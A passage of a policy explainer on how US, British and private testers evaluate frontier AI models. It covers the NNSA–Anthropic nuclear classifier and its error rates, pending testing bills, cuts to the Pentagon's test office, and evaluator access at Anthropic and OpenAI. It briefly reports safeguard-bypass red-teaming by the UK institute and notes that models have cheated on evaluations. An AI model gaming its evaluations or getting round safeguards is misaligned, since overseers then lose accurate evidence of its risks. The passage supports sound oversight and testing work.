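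Officials finished the framework for developers in August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework is supposed to set rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property for the government's access. The order does not classify the framework, so officials chose to keep it private. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In August, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

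On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate accord, also voluntary, on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The accord provides for outside audits, and the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But if the companies choose and pay their auditors, the audits will have the same weakness as the outside review of Microsoft's cloud, which missed the engineers in China.

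### Why nuclear tests are secret

Experts can write difficult chemistry questions without using classified information, but when the subject is nuclear weapons, the question, the correct answer and even the grade may be Restricted Data. Asking about a design choice reveals that it matters, and marking an answer wrong helps narrow down the right one. An AI company can't do this testing alone, because most of its staff lack clearances and wouldn't recognize a correct answer.

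Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration in April 2024. For a year, the agency's staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous information out of it. The results are not public. Anthropic and the agency also looked for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

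The NNSA and Anthropic then developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish work on a weapon from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that Anthropic's team was allowed to read. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.

Anthropic and the NNSA could not test the classifier on real secrets, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. The NNSA therefore supplied example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate more than 300 artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless (the number is from FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. They then revised the classifier and repeated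 the cycle.

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. From these figures one can work out what the test set looked like. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so:

- Harmful prompts missed: 100 − 94.8 = 5.2 percent
- Errors among all prompts: 100 − 96.2 = 3.8 percent
- Harmful share of the test set: 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73 percent

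If there were 300 prompts, only about 81 were harmless. By a common rule of thumb, when an error never occurs in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, here about 3.7 percent. Even a lower rate would matter on a public service, where nearly everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is harmless. If 100,000 people had innocent conversations about nuclear subjects and ten others were trying to build a bomb, a classifier with a false alarm rate of 1 percent would flag about 1,000 innocent people along with nine or ten of the others.

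The classifier raised false alarms in real use when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news. It flagged people who were only discussing the news, and Anthropic needed a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, to clear them. The classifier also caught some of the company's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. Their attacks are better evidence than the artificial prompts because the people who built the classifier didn't write them.

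The classifier presumably can't detect signs that were too secret to put on the list. It would also be little use at Los Alamos, where questions about nuclear weapons are part of the job. A laboratory running a model on its own network has to worry more about whether the answers are right than about who is asking.

### Proposals to make testing mandatory

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to put compulsory testing in the Energy Department. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If training achieves 40 percent of that, the 200,000 chips that xAI's Colossus had in March 2025 could reach the limit in about two weeks:

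- Operations per second: 200,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 8 × 10¹⁹
- Time: 10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 million seconds ≈ 14 days

The limit would therefore apply to the leading developers and almost nobody else. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass it into law, so the limit might stay in place long after developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing.

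Developers would have to join the program and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers that refused could not release a covered model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would run classified tests, using testers as skilled as real attackers, and give each developer a formal report. Where feasible, it would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

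The bill penalizes developers only for refusing to take part. A developer that cooperated fully could still release its model after a very poor report, although the department would have to send Congress a plan within 360 days for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The ban on release would also not stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody.

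The Energy Department is a natural choice to test the models because it has cleared scientists, secure computers and knowledge of weapons that no other civilian agency has. But its testers might be examining products made by the department's business partners.

A 2026 draft from Senate negotiators, reported by Reuters, would have gone further by letting the government block unsafe models, imposing a duty of care on developers and overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Trump remained opposed to regulation (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*), and by September 29 the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett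 and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from the Democratic senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to submit a model for testing or lets an official stop a release because of a failed test.

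### The Pentagon's own tests

The government doesn't need a new law to test the models it uses itself. Congress has required weapons tests for decades. In 1983 it created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, because legislators did not trust the military services to judge equipment they were eager to buy. The director needs Senate confirmation, answers to the defense secretary rather than the officials who run purchases, and reports to Congress every year. A major weapons program normally can't move to full production until the director has reported on whether realistic tests show the weapon works in combat. The manufacturer's employees may not conduct those tests.

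AI testers elsewhere lack this kind of authority, but it fits AI models poorly. The law's strictest requirements apply to large programs with a production line that officials can hold up. A model that reaches a military network as an update to existing software has no production line, and its developer may replace it in a few months. The director can choose to oversee smaller programs, but needs enough staff to do it.

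In May 2025 Hegseth ended the office's contractor support and cut its staff from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 members of the military and one senior executive. He said the office was duplicating work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Some overlap is certain, because the services' own test agencies do most of the actual testing and the office exists to check their tests. The cuts also left fewer people to apply the manual on testing AI systems that the office had published five months earlier.

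Little is publicly known about tests of models on classified networks. The results of the tests on each new version of Claude remain secret. When Emil Michael described the move to other suppliers, he reported which models users preferred. Users' opinions are useful, but neither they nor a cloud service's security authorization show how often a model is wrong about a target.

The Pentagon has published more about an unclassified trial, in which its AI office had more than 200 clinicians and health analysts try three language models on military medical tasks. In January 2025, the office reported more than 800 findings of possible weaknesses or bias. The trial shows that the Pentagon can organize a broad test and that expert users find faults a general benchmark would miss. A similar test of a targeting system would need 200 people with the right clearances and a need to know.

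### Evaluators inside the companies

Some private evaluators now have closer access to the leading developers than the government has publicly said it has. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI made agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

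An evaluator with an employee's access can follow up something odd in an internal message or a training log, whereas one working within an agreed scope tends to focus on questions the company expected. Even a narrow redaction can remove the most important passage, because the strongest evidence about a model's abilities is often what a competitor would most like to read. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank can't remove, the METR staff are there because Anthropic invited them.

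To test a model on a classified network, each evaluator would need a personal clearance, and METR would probably need a facility clearance. If Anthropic sponsored METR's application, it would be vouching for the organization that evaluates its models.

The government would also become a second editor of the evaluator's report, with more power than the first. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence agree to submit related writing for official review for life. Reviewers are supposed to remove only classified information, but if they remove more, the evaluator can't appeal to readers, who may not know what the report was about. A classified report with a public summary would help. The Pentagon's test office has produced both restricted and public editions of its annual report. The summary could at least state whether the evaluator saw everything it asked for.

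An evaluator could also report findings to far fewer people. If a model on an intelligence network invented sources, the evaluator could tell the officials running the program, an inspector general or the congressional committees that oversee it, but not METR's uncleared directors. To get the fault fixed, the evaluator would often have to reproduce it with unclassified data for the developer's researchers.

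### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest foreign equivalent to CAISI. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and renamed it in February 2025. It hired researchers from leading AI companies and had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. It has tested some models jointly with its American counterpart, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

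The UK's AI Security Institute has published more than CAISI about how safeguards fail. In December 2025 it reported that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that the work was getting harder. The time its experts needed to find a general method of getting answers on biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Companies have a reason to cooperate with such testing, since they learn about weaknesses before criminals do.

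The institute is not a regulator and needs developers' consent to test their models. The British government promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. British clearance rules may make secret testing easier to staff, because the usual clearance for Secret material normally depends on several years' residence, not citizenship. Individual posts can have stricter rules. The institute's parent department also promotes AI investment and has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so its interests are mixed, much like the US Commerce Department's.

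| Tester | Basis for access | Who can limit publication | Power to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Developer's agreement | Terms not public | None |
| NSA, under the June 2026 order | Developer's agreement | The government | None over release |
| Pentagon test office | Federal law | The government, for classified findings | Can hold up full production of major weapons |
| METR at Anthropic | Company's invitation | Anthropic, by narrow redaction | None |
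| OpenAI's four assessors | Company's agreement | OpenAI, by redaction or a request for delay | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developer's agreement | Depends on agreements with developers | None |

### Should a tester be able to say no?

A developer that receives a bad test result must now decide whether to delay its product while competitors keep selling theirs. Even a conscientious company will be tempted to accept a weak fix. Supporters of a blocking power argue that someone who doesn't profit from the release should make the decision, and that the public bears most of the harm if a model helps someone spread a disease. Advisory testing also depends on the developer's goodwill, and a developer is most likely to stop cooperating when a finding would be expensive to act on.

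Opponents can point to weaknesses in the tests. The best models still get a third of DualChem's questions wrong, and nobody has established what score should count as too dangerous. CAISI itself has written about models that cheat on evaluations. An official who blocked a model on such evidence might delay useful medical research without improving safety, particularly if a comparable Chinese model was already free to download. Developers might also stop supplying versions without safeguards if the results could be used against them, and testers would then learn less than they do now. Compulsory access would only partly solve that problem, because a reluctant company could comply without helping the testers.

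A power to block any model on classified grounds could also be abused, as Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic suggests. In a contract dispute, it would be a stronger weapon than a supply chain risk designation, and harder to challenge. If Congress created such a power, it could limit each order to a few weeks, require specific written findings and give the developer's cleared lawyers a quick hearing before a judge.

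The case for a blocking power is much stronger in field testing. If a tester keeps a model off a military network, the developer can still sell it to everybody else, and a mistaken refusal leaves soldiers and analysts using the older system for longer. That delay can be serious in wartime, so the defense secretary should be able to overrule the tester, in writing and with notice to Congress. Hegseth could introduce such a rule now by requiring models to pass the test before they are used.

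### Keeping the tester away from the buyer

Congress has separated testing from buying or promotion several times, most clearly when it took reactor licensing away from the agency that promoted nuclear power, and also when it created the Pentagon's test office. A buyer whose program depends on one supplier doesn't want to hear that the product fails. In AI, these roles are becoming less separate. The Pentagon's AI office has reported to Michael since August 2025. He also negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment against it and supervised the move to its competitors. In October 2026 Trump made him one of four leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. If a replacement model performed badly on a secret network, Michael would have an obvious reason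 to play down the problem.

The NSA has a different conflict of interest. It tests models for hacking ability and, according to April 2026 news reports, was also using one of Anthropic's models. An agency that breaks into foreign networks may see a model's ability to find software flaws as an asset. Early access to unreleased models also lets the NSA preview tools it may want to buy. Developers have to trust that its testers won't pass what they learn to colleagues who run hacking operations.

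Completely separating testers from users would have drawbacks. The people who use a system know best which mistakes matter, secret data can't easily move to an outside laboratory, and there are too few cleared AI experts to staff several rival test centers. Part of the solution is to let users help design the tests while someone else runs them and reports the results. The Pentagon's test office already has the legal independence to do this for field testing, but it would need to regain some of the staff it lost and hire people who understand AI. CAISI could lend it methods and specialists. CAISI has no military program to defend, but it belongs to a department that promotes AI exports, so outsiders should be able to check its reports on American models wherever secrecy allows. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should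 have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith".
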